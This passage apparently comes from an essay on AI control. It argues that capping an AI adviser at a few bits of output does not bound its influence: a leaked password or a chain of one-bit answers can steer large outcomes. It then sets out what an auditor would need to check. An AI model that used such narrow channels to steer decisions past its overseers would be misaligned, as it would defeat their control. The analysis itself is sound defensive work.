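The example limits what the system observes rather than what it sends, but we can adapt it to an adviser that knows the password and can send only 50 bits. The adviser cannot send a million-bit message of its own, but it can give the password to an outsider who has one ready. The outcome shares at most 50 bits of information with the adviser's message. If the outsider would otherwise have guessed at random, the password raises the chance that the outsider's message gets through from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1. That is 50 bits of steering from this baseline, no more than the length of the adviser's message, yet it makes all million bits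 of the outcome the ones the outsider wanted.

The password has this effect only because somebody has already built the lock and the channel behind it. Similarly, a signature on a contract or a click on an approval button can have large effects because other people have arranged to act on it. You can't tell how much they have arranged from the number of bits in the signal.

### What an assurance would need besides k

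To show that an adviser is safe to consult, an auditor would first have to find out which decisions depend on its message. The board's vote is easy to identify, but the same "yes" might also trigger a program that orders new servers, or reach investors who trade on the news. One bit can settle all of these decisions if they all follow the same answer, so an auditor who misses some of them will underestimate what the adviser controls.

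For each decision, the auditor would then have to work out what every permitted answer leads to, and assume that the adviser will choose the worst. If the directors are choosing between two office sites and would be content with either, the adviser's motives hardly matter. If a "yes" leads straight to deploying a system that may be unsafe, even a one-bit limit is too loose. The directors could change what a "yes" leads to, for example by making it start a small trial that independent testers can stop. The adviser would still have one bit, but its worst possible answer would do much less harm.

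The auditor also needs to know how many messages the adviser and any other copies of it will send in total. If each "yes" enlarges the trial slightly, ten in a row might amount to a full deployment that nobody would have approved in one step. Ten one-bit answers can form 1,024 different sequences, the same as the number of possible ten-bit answers, and the auditor has to consider where each sequence leads unless someone independently checks the results after every answer.
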